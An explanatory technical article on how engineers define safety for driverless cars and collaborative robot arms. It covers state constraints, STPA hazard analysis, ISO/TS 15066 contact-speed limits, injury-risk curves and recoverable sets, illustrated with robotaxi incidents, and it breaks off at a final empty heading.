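# Defining safety by the states of an autonomous system, from explicit limits to the avoidance of harm

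## What it means to define safety by a system's states

Before engineers can design or test a safe robot, driverless car or aircraft, someone has to define what "safe" means for it. Control engineers, who study machines that act on their own sensor readings, usually describe the conditions a machine can be in and forbid some of them. For example, a driverless car must not touch a pedestrian, and a quadrotor (a small aircraft with four rotors) must not hit the ceiling. Such a rule is called a *safety specification*, and it can range from a limit on a single number to a general promise that nothing bad will happen.

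Broad definitions of safety are closer to what most people mean by the word. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". But no sensor measures unacceptable risk, so someone has to translate the definition into quantities the system can measure, such as a car's speed and its distance from a person in the road. The translation can leave out an important harm or forbid something harmless.

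### A car on a street with parked vans

A driverless car is travelling at 30 km/h on a city street, with vans parked along both kerbs and people crossing between them. A few quantities describe the situation at any moment: the car's position and speed, the distance to the nearest person, and the direction in which that person is walking. The values of these quantities at a given moment make up the *state*. The state changes as the car drives, and the sequence of states from the start of the trip to the end is a *run*. The *controller* is the part of the car that takes in the state and picks the next action, such as braking or steering.

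The state has to describe the street as well as the car. *Automatic Generation of Communication Requirements for Enforcing Multi-Agent Safety* (Kim, Arcak and colleagues, 2016) describes two cars heading straight for each other, each able to keep its lane or switch. They avoid a crash only if exactly one switches. Neither choice is safe or unsafe on its own, so an engineer who describes only one car cannot specify what to avoid.

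A *constraint* is a condition that every state must meet, such as a speed of at most 30 km/h. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) gives the example of a car whose position must stay inside its lane. The survey separates hard constraints, which the system must always satisfy, from probabilistic constraints, which it must satisfy with a stated probability, and soft constraints, which its designers only encourage it to satisfy. The *failure set* contains the states that count as failures in themselves, such as being in contact with a pedestrian.

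In theory the two ideas are equivalent, since the permitted states are typically all those outside the failure set. In practice, a car doing 31 km/h on an empty street can break the speed constraint without hurting anyone, and a car doing 12 km/h can satisfy it and still knock someone over. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, uses *violation* to mean only that a requirement was not met, whether or not anyone was hurt.

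*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) sets out a compact way to check a whole run against a constraint. The engineer picks a function $l(x)$ that gives the margin left in state $x$, which is zero or more inside the limits and negative outside them. The run stays within the limits if the lowest value of $l$ is zero or more. Suppose the car must keep at least 1 metre from everyone, so that $l$ is the distance to the nearest person minus 1. With distances of 20, 12, 5, 1.5 and 3 metres over the run, the margins are 19, 11, 4, 0.5 and 2. The lowest is 0.5, so the run passes. If the closest distance had been 0.4 metres, the lowest margin would have been −0.6 and the run would have failed, however much room the car left at other times.

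A single safe run is weak evidence that a controller is safe. Kim and colleagues count a controller as safe only if every run, from every permitted starting state, stays inside the safe set. They also point out the awkward consequence that two vehicles that must not collide can satisfy this definition by never moving. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that a state can obey every limit now and still lead inevitably to a violation. Engineers therefore also look for *recoverable* states, from which some way of acting avoids failure for good.

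### From the speed limit to "bad things do not happen"

Constraints and failure sets are only one family of definitions. On 26 February 2025, Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania ran a workshop there for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) to work on safe learning systems, along with others from machine learning. One of its four working groups worked on defining safety. According to the workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the group arranged the definitions that refer to a system's state by how abstract they are, from "an autonomous car never drives above the speed limit" to "bad things do not happen", but did not settle on a single definition of safety.

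Four kinds of definition are at the concrete end. Safe sets are the permitted regions of states described above. Temporal rules specify order and timing, often in a temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold always, eventually, or until something else happens. For example, a rule might require the car to wait at a crossing until the last person has reached the kerb. The participants put "reach-avoid" sets in the same group. These add a goal to the prohibition, so the car must reach the end of the street without touching anybody, and a car that never moves doesn't qualify. The third kind, absence of outliers, means that the system never produces or meets anything far from what its designers have seen before. The fourth is an empirical measure, such as miles driven without an accident.

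The participants put "avoiding harm" and "avoiding catastrophic failures" at the abstract end. They also discussed small inconveniences that compound into a catastrophe. A driverless car that stops in the road for two minutes is a nuisance to the driver behind it. If forty cars from the same fleet stop on neighbouring streets at once, ambulances can't get through, even though each car is doing the same thing as the single stopped car.

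The participants also distinguished two other kinds of safety, safety against adversaries and safety as people perceive it. Their report records a day's discussion, and they neither ranked nor tested the definitions. It is good evidence of how widely researchers' usage varies, but not of which usage works best.

One weakness of defining safety abstractly, as the avoidance of harm, is that the meaning of "harm" can change. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from the definition common in safety science, which counts harms to human health, property and the environment. It argues that people who discuss AI have since stretched "safety" to cover new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice, and milder ones, such as effects on mental wellbeing. It takes no position on whether this is progress overall. In a specification, though, two people can agree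 that a car must "avoid harm" and mean different things by it, which is much harder to do with a speed limit of 30 km/h.

### What an inspector would have to look at

Definitions of safety are easier to rank by what an inspector would need to see to catch a breach than by how abstract they are. The inspector might need to see a single state, a whole run, many runs, or a run together with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

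| The definition | What reveals a breach | A breach on the street |
|---|---|---|
| The state stays inside a safe set | One state | The car is doing 34 km/h, or is touching a pedestrian |
| Events follow a required order | One run | The car moves off before the person has reached the kerb |
| Outliers or accidents are rare enough | Many runs | The fleet hits more people per million kilometres than the target allows |
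| Nobody comes to harm | A comparison with what would have happened | A pedestrian ends up worse off than if the car had acted differently |

How to classify "avoiding catastrophic failures" depends on how people define "catastrophic." If they can agree on a list of catastrophes, each becomes a state to forbid. If they leave the term undefined, someone has to judge each outcome individually.

A real crash similar to the street example shows how far the verdicts can differ. On 23 January 2026, a robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the child got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV stopped in front. The robotaxi,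 which was travelling at 17 mph, braked, hit her and stopped almost immediately. She reported minor injuries.

The car was going 17 mph where the limit was 25 mph. The crash happened about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone, a distance a car covers in 1.6 seconds at that speed, and inside the zone 17 mph would have been a violation. Although the car met the speed constraint, it was clearly in the failure set, because it touched a pedestrian. The two definitions therefore disagree about the same few seconds, even though an inspector can check each of them in a single instant.

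Even a speed rule can be checked only if the state includes the right quantities. In October 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began to evaluate a petition about an estimated 1,000 Tesla robotaxis. According to NHTSA (2026), the petitioner alleges that the vehicles exceed posted limits in active school zones, and supplied three links to video footage. A single frame could prove a breach only if it showed both the vehicle's speed and that the zone was active, as indicated by the hour or a flashing sign.

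Some breaches can't be identified from a single frame because they depend on the order of events. In an earlier case, a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus, past its extended stop arm, while students were getting off. A photograph of the car beside the bus would not show whether the car had driven past the arm or had already been alongside when the arm came out. NHTSA investigators also considered how much Waymo's cars drove. The cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding about two million a week, so the investigators judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before. In November 2026, the regulator opened a recall query, its procedure for checking whether a recall was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, as reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

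A count of accidents over many runs is hard to interpret without knowing the distance driven and what was counted as an accident. The Santa Monica crash was the second time a Waymo vehicle had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Two contacts would be alarming over one million miles, but much less so over a hundred million. The definition of an accident also affects the count. According to Waymo's public crash statistics, 43% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, involved a change in speed of less than 1 mph, which usually means dents and scratches. Leaving these out would shrink the count considerably, but including them makes it hard to compare with human driving, because the company cannot estimate with high certainty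 how often human drivers have such minor collisions.

Waymo defends the Santa Monica car by comparing its impact speed with a human driver's. The car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 before it hit the child. *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) cites Waymo's peer-reviewed model, in which a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the modelled car would have had more than five times as much energy at impact.

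But the comparison is only as good as the choice of driver to compare the car with. Waymo's imagined driver meets "this same situation", with the car already there when the child appears. In the notice that opened the regulator's inquiry (NHTSA, 2026), investigators ask whether the car showed "appropriate caution" so near a school at drop-off time, and they also ask about posted speed limits. A driver who had approached at 10 mph sets a different standard from one who brakes well from 17 mph. Waymo has since built a newer model of a competent driver, which can run through thousands of scenarios without manual coding, and presents it as a step toward an approach that the whole industry could share (Waymo, 2026). The model makes the comparison easier to run, but people still have to decide which driver to compare the car with.

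### Spilled water, and a car that stopped

Participants in the NSF workshop agreed that safety depends on context. In their example, a robot spills water. Somebody can mop it up in a laboratory, but the same puddle can cause a fall in the home of a person who needs assistance. If the state includes only the robot's position and the water on the floor, both situations have the same state, so any rule based on it must allow both or forbid both.

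The obvious fix is to lengthen the list. If it includes who is in the room and how steadily they walk, the states differ again. This works as long as people can foresee what to add. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, doubt that they can for a household robot that takes on any chore. They define physical safety in the familiar way, as the avoidance of an unsafe subset of physical states, but give examples of danger that geometry alone does not reveal: peanuts served to someone with an allergy, an uncut blueberry handed to a one-year-old, a blanket left on a space heater. They consider it infeasible to list all such cases, and extremely hard to define a state that captures both the shapes and the meanings of things. They see no sharp boundary between the physical cases and the others. The cases vary in how much the judgement depends on context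 and in how long the harm takes to arrive. For example, a collision hurts at once, while a blanket on a heater may do nothing for an hour.

Designers have driverless cars stop when they cannot continue, and call this stopped state a *minimal risk condition*. A stationary car stays within every speed limit and cannot drive into anyone, but it can still cause harm by blocking the way. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reconstructs an incident in Austin, Texas, in which a driverless car stopped unexpectedly near an emergency scene and obstructed an emergency medical crew until first responders steered it away by hand. On a street with no emergency, the same stop might only have delayed the people behind it by a minute.

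Safety depends on how many vehicles behave the same way, as well as where they operate. The workshop's participants noted that one bad driver does less harm than a whole fleet whose shared software makes the same unsafe choice. A specification that covers one car at a time has no variable for the rest of the fleet.

### The order of the work

Someone writing a specification for the street can begin with the *losses*, the outcomes that people want to avoid, such as an injured pedestrian, a dented van or a blocked ambulance. The writer then turns these into limits on things the car can measure. A car inside all its limits may already be going too fast to stop, so the writer next has to identify which states are recoverable. Two rules will eventually conflict, as when the car can give a cyclist room only by crossing the centre line, and the writer has to rank them. Brakes and sensors sometimes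 fail, so the specification also needs a limit on how many failures may happen over a given distance.

Some of what people care about will still not fit into any of this. For the blanket on the heater, they may have to use examples of failure, rules in ordinary language, or a formal definition of harm. They also have to choose how specific to be, which affects every earlier step. A speed limit is specific enough for anyone with a radar gun to check. A duty to avoid harm also covers the ambulance in Austin, but the car's designers then have to work out what it requires on each street.

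## Working from harms to hazardous states and numerical limits

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one method for turning losses into limits that a car can measure. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains it step by step. Older techniques start with a part that can break and trace the events that follow. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, meaning that nothing kept the system within certain constraints, whether or not any part broke. This suits a driverless car, which can hit somebody while every component works as its designers intended.

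### From losses to constraints

The analyst first asks who has a stake in the system and what each of them values, then restates each of those values as a loss. On the street, pedestrians want to stay unhurt, the van owners want their vans undented, and an ambulance crew needs to get through. Leveson and Thomas let analysts include any loss a stakeholder finds unacceptable, even damage to a company's reputation, and ask them to record the losses they decide to leave out.

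A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. The analyst inverts the hazard to get a constraint. The table shows this for the car, with placeholder figures.

| Hazard: a state of the car | Surroundings that turn it into a loss | Loss | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving within 1 metre of a person | The person steps towards the car | Injury | While moving, keep at least 1 metre from everyone |
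| Passing a gap between vans at more than 15 km/h | A child runs out of the gap | Injury | Pass such gaps at 15 km/h or less |
| Moving within half a metre of a parked van | The van pulls out | Damage | While moving, keep at least half a metre from parked vehicles |
| Standing in the only free lane for more than 30 seconds | An ambulance comes up behind | A patient waits longer | After stopping, clear the lane within 30 seconds |

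Each constraint is linked to a hazard, and each hazard to a loss, so an engineer who later wants to raise the 15 km/h limit can see that it is there to protect children rather than to prevent damage to paintwork.

Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to write "brake failure" as a hazard, because it is one possible cause of a hazard, and an analyst who starts from it may overlook collisions in which the brakes work perfectly. They also advise against the word "unsafe", since a hazard such as "the car is in an unsafe state" does not specify which states are unsafe. Even so, one of their own examples is a vehicle that does not maintain a "safe distance" from obstacles, and someone still has to specify that distance in metres.

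Some constraints apply only after a hazard has occurred. If the car comes within a metre of a person, it must detect this and act to prevent contact. Leveson and Thomas would not yet prescribe a particular sensor or braking system, because an early choice can rule out a better one. In the later steps of STPA, analysts examine which commands could break a constraint and why someone or something might give them. The car might brake too late because it misread the scene, for example, or it might send the right command to brakes that do not respond.

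### Why the child behind the van is not a hazard

In STPA, the hazard on this street is the car's speed as it passes the gap. The child behind the van, whom we would call the hazard in everyday speech, is part of the surroundings.

Leveson and Thomas give a practical reason for this, using a nuclear power plant as their example. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone may depend on the wind and on how close the nearest city is. The engineers cannot control the wind and may have had no say in how close the city is, but they can control the release, so they should call the release the hazard. Similarly, the car's designers cannot influence when children run into the road, but they do set the car's speed.

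It also follows that a hazard counts even when it causes no harm. A car that passes the gap at 30 km/h has entered the hazardous state whether or not anyone is standing there, so an inspector can count these events before anyone is injured.

Taking the worst case literally, though, would rule out driving. Somebody could fall under a car doing 5 km/h, so every moving car is in a state that leads to a loss in some surroundings. Leveson and Thomas discuss the similar case of an aircraft in flight, and answer that a hazard has to be a state the system never needs to be in. Cars need to move, so moving is not a hazard, but this rule does not help the analyst choose between 15 and 20 km/h beside the vans. The analyst has to decide how sudden a pedestrian's movement the car must allow for. That is a judgement about acceptable risk, even though the resulting limit reads like a plain description of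 the car.

Analysts also choose where the system ends, and a wider boundary can include hazards that no single vehicle has. If the system includes the operator's dispatching software as well as the car, "three cars standing on the same block" is a state of the system, and the operator can prevent it by sending the next car another way. Koopman and Widen (2024) suggest such a rule in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, where a robotaxi avoids a road on which another has already got stuck.

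### How much should count as a loss

Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, think the car industry works from too short a list of losses. ISO 26262, a standard on the failure of electronic systems in road vehicles, defines harm as physical injury or damage to persons, and traces hazards to malfunctions. A robotaxi that becomes confused, stops as designed and holds up a fire engine has neither malfunctioned nor injured anybody. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. According to Koopman and Widen, nobody has definitively shown that any of these incidents hurt someone, but the incidents delayed crews and diverted their attention from the emergency.

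Other standards are broader. ISO 21448 covers dangerous behaviour by a vehicle in which nothing has broken, though it keeps the older definition of safety. UL 4600, which is specific to autonomous vehicles, extends "loss" to property, animals and the environment. Koopman and Widen would add damage to the vehicle and "negative societal externalities", which would include the delayed fire engine.

Koopman and Widen would also change what it means for a vehicle to be safe. Engineers usually estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and reduce the risk until what remains is not "unreasonable", a legal as well as a technical standard. Under the new definition, a safe vehicle must meet a set of constraints, and a limit on total risk is only one of them. Koopman and Widen ask readers to imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Suppose a city has 100 road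 deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians, and the technology cuts the total to 50, 40 of them pedestrians. Measured by total risk alone, this is a large improvement, but all of it goes to people in vehicles, whose deaths fall from 80 to 10. The technology would fail a constraint that no group of road users may end up worse off.

Koopman and Widen acknowledge that a constraint can increase total harm. Their example is a car that rolls slowly through stop signs when the crossing appears clear. Such a car might have fewer rear-end collisions, but it would break the law by design, and one manufacturer had to recall software that rolled through stops at up to 5.6 mph. Anyone who treats the law as a constraint has to accept the extra rear-end collisions, if there are any. That seems right for stop signs, because pedestrians and other drivers rely on them, but every other constraint would need its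 own justification. Koopman and Widen leave open what to do when stakeholders disagree about which constraints to include.

A longer list of losses also broadens what "safety" means. Fearnley and Habli see benefits in broader uses of the word, which push developers to state which harms they have considered and for whom they have reduced them. But they also think that if everything becomes a safety issue, the word may no longer be useful for guiding work, and that people who merge safety with other good things will find it harder to see trade-offs between them. They quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asks readers to imagine that the US agency for workplace safety also had to prevent discrimination at work.

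This worry doesn't apply to most of Koopman and Widen's list, because most of it fits the traditional definition that Fearnley and Habli start from. Even a blocked ambulance threatens somebody's health, if slightly less directly. Some of the incidents and trends that Koopman and Widen use as examples are harder to fit. They mention robotaxis that draw passengers away from safer public transport, and they note that 11 of the fire department's 74 reports came from around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district where companies kept testing.

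STPA suggests sorting these cases by whether anyone can name a state of the car or the fleet that leads to the loss. If nobody can, no constraint on the car or the fleet will prevent it. The ambulance case passes this test easily. The Tenderloin case also passes, because an operator can measure and limit how much of its driving takes place in one district. Falling bus ridership is much harder to trace to anything a car does on a street, and a city worried about it would do better to look at its transport policy than at the car's specification.

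### How fast a robot arm may touch somebody

The distances and speeds in the table were placeholders. For industrial robot arms that work beside people without a fence, engineers have derived the equivalent numbers from measurements of the human body. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) recount in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the 2011 edition of the main standard, ISO 10218, did not address this kind of work. In 2016, a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, set limits on force, pressure and speed for such work.

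Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstruct how a limit on force becomes a limit on speed. They model the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The arm has an effective mass $m_R$, roughly the part of its mass that pushes at the point of contact. The part of the body that it hits has an effective mass $m_H$, and the spring, with stiffness $k$, stands for the flesh in between. The arm arrives at speed $v$ while the person is at rest. The flesh is at its most compressed when both masses are moving at the same speed, and conservation of momentum gives that speed as

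$$v_* = \frac{m_R}{m_R + m_H}\,v.$$

The two masses together now have less kinetic energy than the arm had on its own before the collision. In this model the difference has all gone into the spring:

$$\tfrac12 m_R v^2 - \tfrac12 (m_R + m_H)\,v_*^2 = \tfrac12 \mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}.$$

A spring under a force $F$ holds energy $F^2/2k$. If $F$ is the largest force that the body region may receive, then setting the two energies equal and solving for $v$ gives the highest permitted contact speed:

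$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}.$$

The moving parts of the UR10e arm, for example, have a mass of about 30 kg. Under ISO/TS 15066, engineers may use half of this, plus any payload, as the effective mass. With an empty gripper, $m_R$ is therefore 15 kg. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2020) also uses this value. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists the specification's values for several body regions. The chest has an effective mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a permitted force of 140 N for lasting contact. For a brief impact, the force limit doubles to 280 N. So μ is 15 × 40 / 55 = 10.9 kg, and the speed limit is 280 / √(10.9 × 25,000), or about 0.54 metres per second.

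| Contact with the arm | Permitted force | Stiffness | μ | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief knock to the chest | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 10.9 kg | 0.54 m/s |
| Brief knock to the abdomen | 220 N | 10 N/mm | 10.9 kg | 0.67 m/s |
| Hand trapped against a table | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 15 kg | 0.13 m/s |

The abdomen has a lower force limit than the chest, but the arm is allowed to hit it faster because the abdomen is softer. It gives way by 22 mm before the force reaches its limit, whereas the chest gives way by only 11 mm. A trapped hand cannot move away, so Svarny and colleagues treat its mass as infinite, which makes μ equal to the arm's own 15 kg. The permitted speed for the same arm therefore varies by a factor of five, depending on what it might hit and whether the person can recoil. Whoever installs the arm has to work out which contacts are possible, and at a workbench the trapped hand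 will often set the speed limit.

The formula uses the speed of the arm relative to the person. Someone who leans towards the arm at 0.5 metres per second uses up nearly all the speed allowed for contact with the chest. Someone who walks into it at 1 metre per second exceeds the limit even if the arm is still. Zanella and colleagues themselves ask what a robot could do to stay "safe" when a person runs into it while it is standing still.

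Svarny and colleagues tested the formula by driving two arms down onto a force gauge 934 times in total, at different speeds and places. For a UR10e moving at 0.3 metres per second towards a trapped hand, the formula predicts about 320 N wherever contact happens. The model they fitted to their measurements gives about 450 N at a low point 61 cm from the base, and about 210 N at a higher point 89 cm away. The formula is therefore too lenient in some places and too strict in others. They also found that the UR10e bounces back on contact and never traps the hand. If the higher limit for brief contact therefore applies, the arm can safely move at 0.36 metres per second in a favourable spot, almost three times the 0.13 in the table.

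### Whose pain the limits measure

The values from ISO/TS 15066 are still current. According to Zanella and colleagues, an annex to the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 keeps the limits for both kinds of contact unchanged. The contents list in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) marks that annex as "informative", meaning it gives guidance, not requirements, although limiting power and force appears among the requirements.

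The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed a small plunger against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure became painful. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, explains that the limits correspond to the third quartile of the results. On the usual reading, this means that three quarters of the results lie at or below the limit, so contact at the limit would already hurt most of the volunteers a little. The force limits, which the speed formula uses, came from a review of 180 published sources and mark the onset of injuries too slight to reach the lowest grade on the usual medical scale. A contact can meet the force limit but exceed the pressure limit. A knock of 280 N through a padded surface of 4 square centimetres puts 70 N on each square centimetre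 of the breastbone, well under the 240 N per square centimetre that the guide allows for a brief knock. Through a metal edge of 1 square centimetre, the same force produces 280 N per square centimetre, which is over the limit. The two contacts can have the same speed and mass, so the state has to include the shape of the tool.

The 2025 edition also lets manufacturers avoid much of this detail. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) describes a new class of robots whose moving parts weigh no more than 10 kg and which cannot exceed 250 mm per second or 50 N, even with their safety software switched off. A force of 50 N spread over half a square centimetre is 100 N per square centimetre, which is below the onset of pain at every place in the Mainz study. These robots satisfy the limit because of how they are built, but they are too weak for many jobs.

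Researchers disagree about whether the limits are too high or too low. Svarny and colleagues report that many regard them as too strict, while some newer studies find that pain begins earlier than the specification assumes and varies widely from person to person. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute that has run its own pain studies, described most of the limits as provisional because the committee lacked a complete set of reliable values when it published them. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* reports that results from newer experiments with moving impacts have gone to the standards committees for the next revision. *Collaborative Safety*, from the German standards body DIN, lists a project on these thresholds that began in June 2025.

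ISO restricts the standard to workplaces where the public has little or no access and the people present are "working adults". Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition explicitly excludes service robots that deal with the public and consumer products for the home. The chest limit comes from healthy adults, so an engineer who uses it for a household robot is applying it to toddlers and people with brittle bones.

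Some losses at the workbench have no numerical limit. The eyes and throat have no permitted contact force, so DGUV tells designers to prevent any contact with them. In the same guide, DGUV also says that the arm must not knock anyone over, and lists mental strain among the particular hazards of working beside such a machine. Neither has an entry in the table of limits, so an arm can meet every force limit and still cause mental strain to the person next to it.

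### Choosing an impact speed for the car

The robot arm's standard is too strict for cars. For a 1,500 kg car and a 40 kg chest, the same formula gives a limit of 0.28 metres per second, or about 1 km/h. A car that could never touch anyone at more than 1 km/h would hardly be able to drive beside pedestrians. Road engineers therefore start from the chance of serious injury rather than the onset of pain, and they describe that chance with a curve that rises with impact speed.

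Researchers can build such a curve from records of real crashes. For each struck pedestrian they need an estimate of the car's speed at impact and the severity of the injury, and they then fit a smooth curve to the share of people who were badly hurt at each speed. A common choice is an S-shaped function. The following one has invented numbers, chosen to make the arithmetic easy:

$$R(v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(50 - v)/10}}$$

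Here $v$ is the impact speed in km/h and $R$ is the risk of serious injury, which is one half at 50 km/h. To get a limit, somebody has to choose an acceptable risk and read the speed off the curve. If they accept a 10% risk of serious injury to a person the car hits, the impact speed must be no more than 28 km/h. The limit is 21 km/h for a 5% risk and 4 km/h for a 1% risk. The choice of acceptable risk can't be derived from the curve, and the limit at 10% is seven times the limit at 1%.

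The curve is also least reliable at low speeds, where a cautious person would want to use it. It gives a risk of 0.7% even at a standstill, which is an artefact of its shape. People seldom report a bump that leaves no mark, so the gentlest collisions tend to be missing from the records, and a curve fitted to those records will make slow impacts look more dangerous than they are.

A single curve also averages over everyone in the records. Suppose that the whole curve lies 10 km/h lower for frail people, so that half of them suffer a serious injury at 40 km/h. The limit of 28 km/h, chosen to keep the risk at 10%, then exposes them to a risk of 23%. Outside a primary school or a care home, the limit should not be based on the average pedestrian. The shape of the vehicle's front also affects the risk, because a tall, flat bonnet hits a different part of a child's body than a low bonnet does.

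Someone would also need a curve of this kind to judge Waymo's defence of its car in Santa Monica, which was that a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. Five times the energy does not make a serious injury five times as likely, so estimating how much the lower speed reduced the risk of serious injury requires a curve that applies to children.

Even a perfect curve would not determine the 15 km/h in the table, which is a driving speed, because the curve concerns the speed at which the car hits someone. The difference between the two speeds depends on how much the car can brake before impact. There is no similar curve for the ambulance, so the 30 seconds in the last row remain a guess, though a delay of that length could matter more to a patient than a slow bump would to a pedestrian.

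### How a missing hazard comes to light

Even if a team derives every constraint correctly from its list of hazards, the list may still be missing a hazard. In operation, this shows up as a loss or near miss in which the car broke none of its constraints.

Koopman and Widen describe a crash in which a vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but struck her too. After stopping, the robotaxi lost track of her and dragged her underneath it as it pulled over to the side of the road. The company tried to present this as an unforeseeable freak event. Koopman and Widen reply that a vehicle that has just struck someone should not move until it has located that person.

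The table for the street has no row for the hazard "moving after a collision without knowing where the person is". Its last row would even have encouraged the manoeuvre, since it requires a stopped car to clear the lane within 30 seconds. Inverting the missing hazard gives the constraint, but adding it creates a conflict with the ambulance row, so the specification also has to define which of the two takes priority.

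In most of Koopman and Widen's other cases, nobody was hurt and the evidence came from outsiders. Robotaxis dragged emergency tape and fallen power lines down a street. One drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. A group of them stopped when a concert elsewhere in the area overloaded the mobile phone network. An operator that records only collisions would have counted none of these incidents. Fire crews and road workers noticed them first, which is a good reason to include such people as stakeholders from the start and to give them an easy way to complain later.

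Sometimes a hazard shows only as a pattern across several events. US regulators investigated a driver-assistance system after repeated collisions with emergency vehicles, which eventually reached at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death. Koopman and Widen point out that the eventual recall did not rest on a single defect that engineers could reproduce. In the crashes, the system had typically operated outside the conditions it was designed for and done too little to keep the driver's attention on the road.

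Engineers cannot rely on testing before launch to find every such hazard, because there may be a great many that are each very rare. Suppose a car faces 1,000 unlisted hazards, each of which turns up on average once in 100 million kilometres. Together they turn up once every 100,000 kilometres. A test programme of 10 million kilometres would reveal about 95 of them. If the engineers fix all of those, about 905 remain, and the car still meets one about every 110,000 kilometres. For this reason, Koopman and Widen want the definition of safety engineering to cover a vehicle's whole life. They point to UL 4600, which requires companies to track indicators of safety in service and to correct the design as new hazards appear.

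## Finding the states from which an accident can still be avoided

To tell whether a car can still avoid a person ahead, an engineer needs to know its stopping distance. Suppose that the car on the street with the parked vans takes half a second to detect a person and apply its brakes, and then slows by 6 metres per second every second. At a speed of $v$ metres per second, it travels $0.5v$ metres before the brakes act and another $v^2/12$ metres while they act. Its stopping distance in metres is therefore

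$$D(v) = 0.5\,v + \frac{v^2}{12}.$$

From 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, the car needs about 10 metres to stop. From 50 km/h it needs 23 metres.

### Obeying the limit with no room to stop

The car is doing a legal 30 km/h when a person steps out 8 metres ahead. At that moment it satisfies the speed constraint and is outside the failure set, because it is not touching anyone. But only 3.8 metres remain when the brakes begin to act, and the vans leave no room to steer around the person, so the car hits them at about 17 km/h. The car was already in a *doomed state* when the person stepped out. Such a state is not yet a failure, but no available action can prevent one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* gives a more extreme example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph.

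Braking is still worthwhile in a doomed state, because a car that slows from 30 km/h to 17 km/h has lost about two thirds of its kinetic energy. A specification that sorts states only into recoverable and doomed does not account for this reduction, so it needs a separate rule for what the car should do once a collision is certain.

To keep the car out of doomed states, an engineer can solve the formula for the maximum speed at which the car may travel if somebody could appear at a given distance. The maximum is 26 km/h for 8 metres, 16 km/h for 4 metres and less than 6 km/h for 1 metre. The limit of 15 km/h beside the gaps between the vans, which was only a placeholder in the hazard analysis, therefore amounts to assuming that nobody will step out less than 3.5 metres ahead. Someone still has to decide whether that assumption is cautious enough, but they can now measure the gaps.

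*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of how vehicles prepare for events that may happen, treats a blocked view as a separate condition. The car's brakes and tyres work as before, but it has fewer safe states because somebody may be behind the obstruction, so it has to slow down before anyone appears.

### The recoverable set

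The *recoverable set* contains every state from which some way of acting avoids failure forever. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) calls this set by its mathematical name, the viability kernel, and points out that a run that leaves it will fail within a finite time. If the person stands still, the car's recoverable set is every combination of distance and speed in which the distance is at least $D(v)$.

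Engineers cannot check every moment of an endless future, so they look for a set of states that the system never has to leave. A set is *forward invariant* under a particular controller if every run that starts inside it stays inside it. It is *control invariant* if, from each of its states, at least one permitted action leads to another state in the set. If a control-invariant set contains no failures, the car can avoid failure indefinitely by looking one step ahead each time and choosing an action that keeps it in the set. The set of states with at least $D(v)$ metres of room is control invariant, because full braking reduces the distance the car needs as fast as it uses up the distance available. The set of all states without contact is not, because it includes states from which contact can no longer be avoided, such as the car travelling at 30 km/h with a person 8 metres ahead.

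Some control-invariant sets, such as the set of parked states, are easy to find but of little use. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2024) describe in *The Safety Filter* how prototype driverless cars gave up on merging onto a moderately busy highway and took the exit ramp instead. Engineers therefore want the largest control-invariant set that contains no failures, which is the recoverable set.

The size of this set depends on the car as well as the street. If the car's designers cut its delay from 0.5 to 0.2 seconds, it could stop from 30 km/h in 7.5 metres, before reaching the person 8 metres ahead. If they instead improved its braking from 6 to 8 metres per second squared, it would need 8.5 metres and would still hit them.

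### Working backwards from failure

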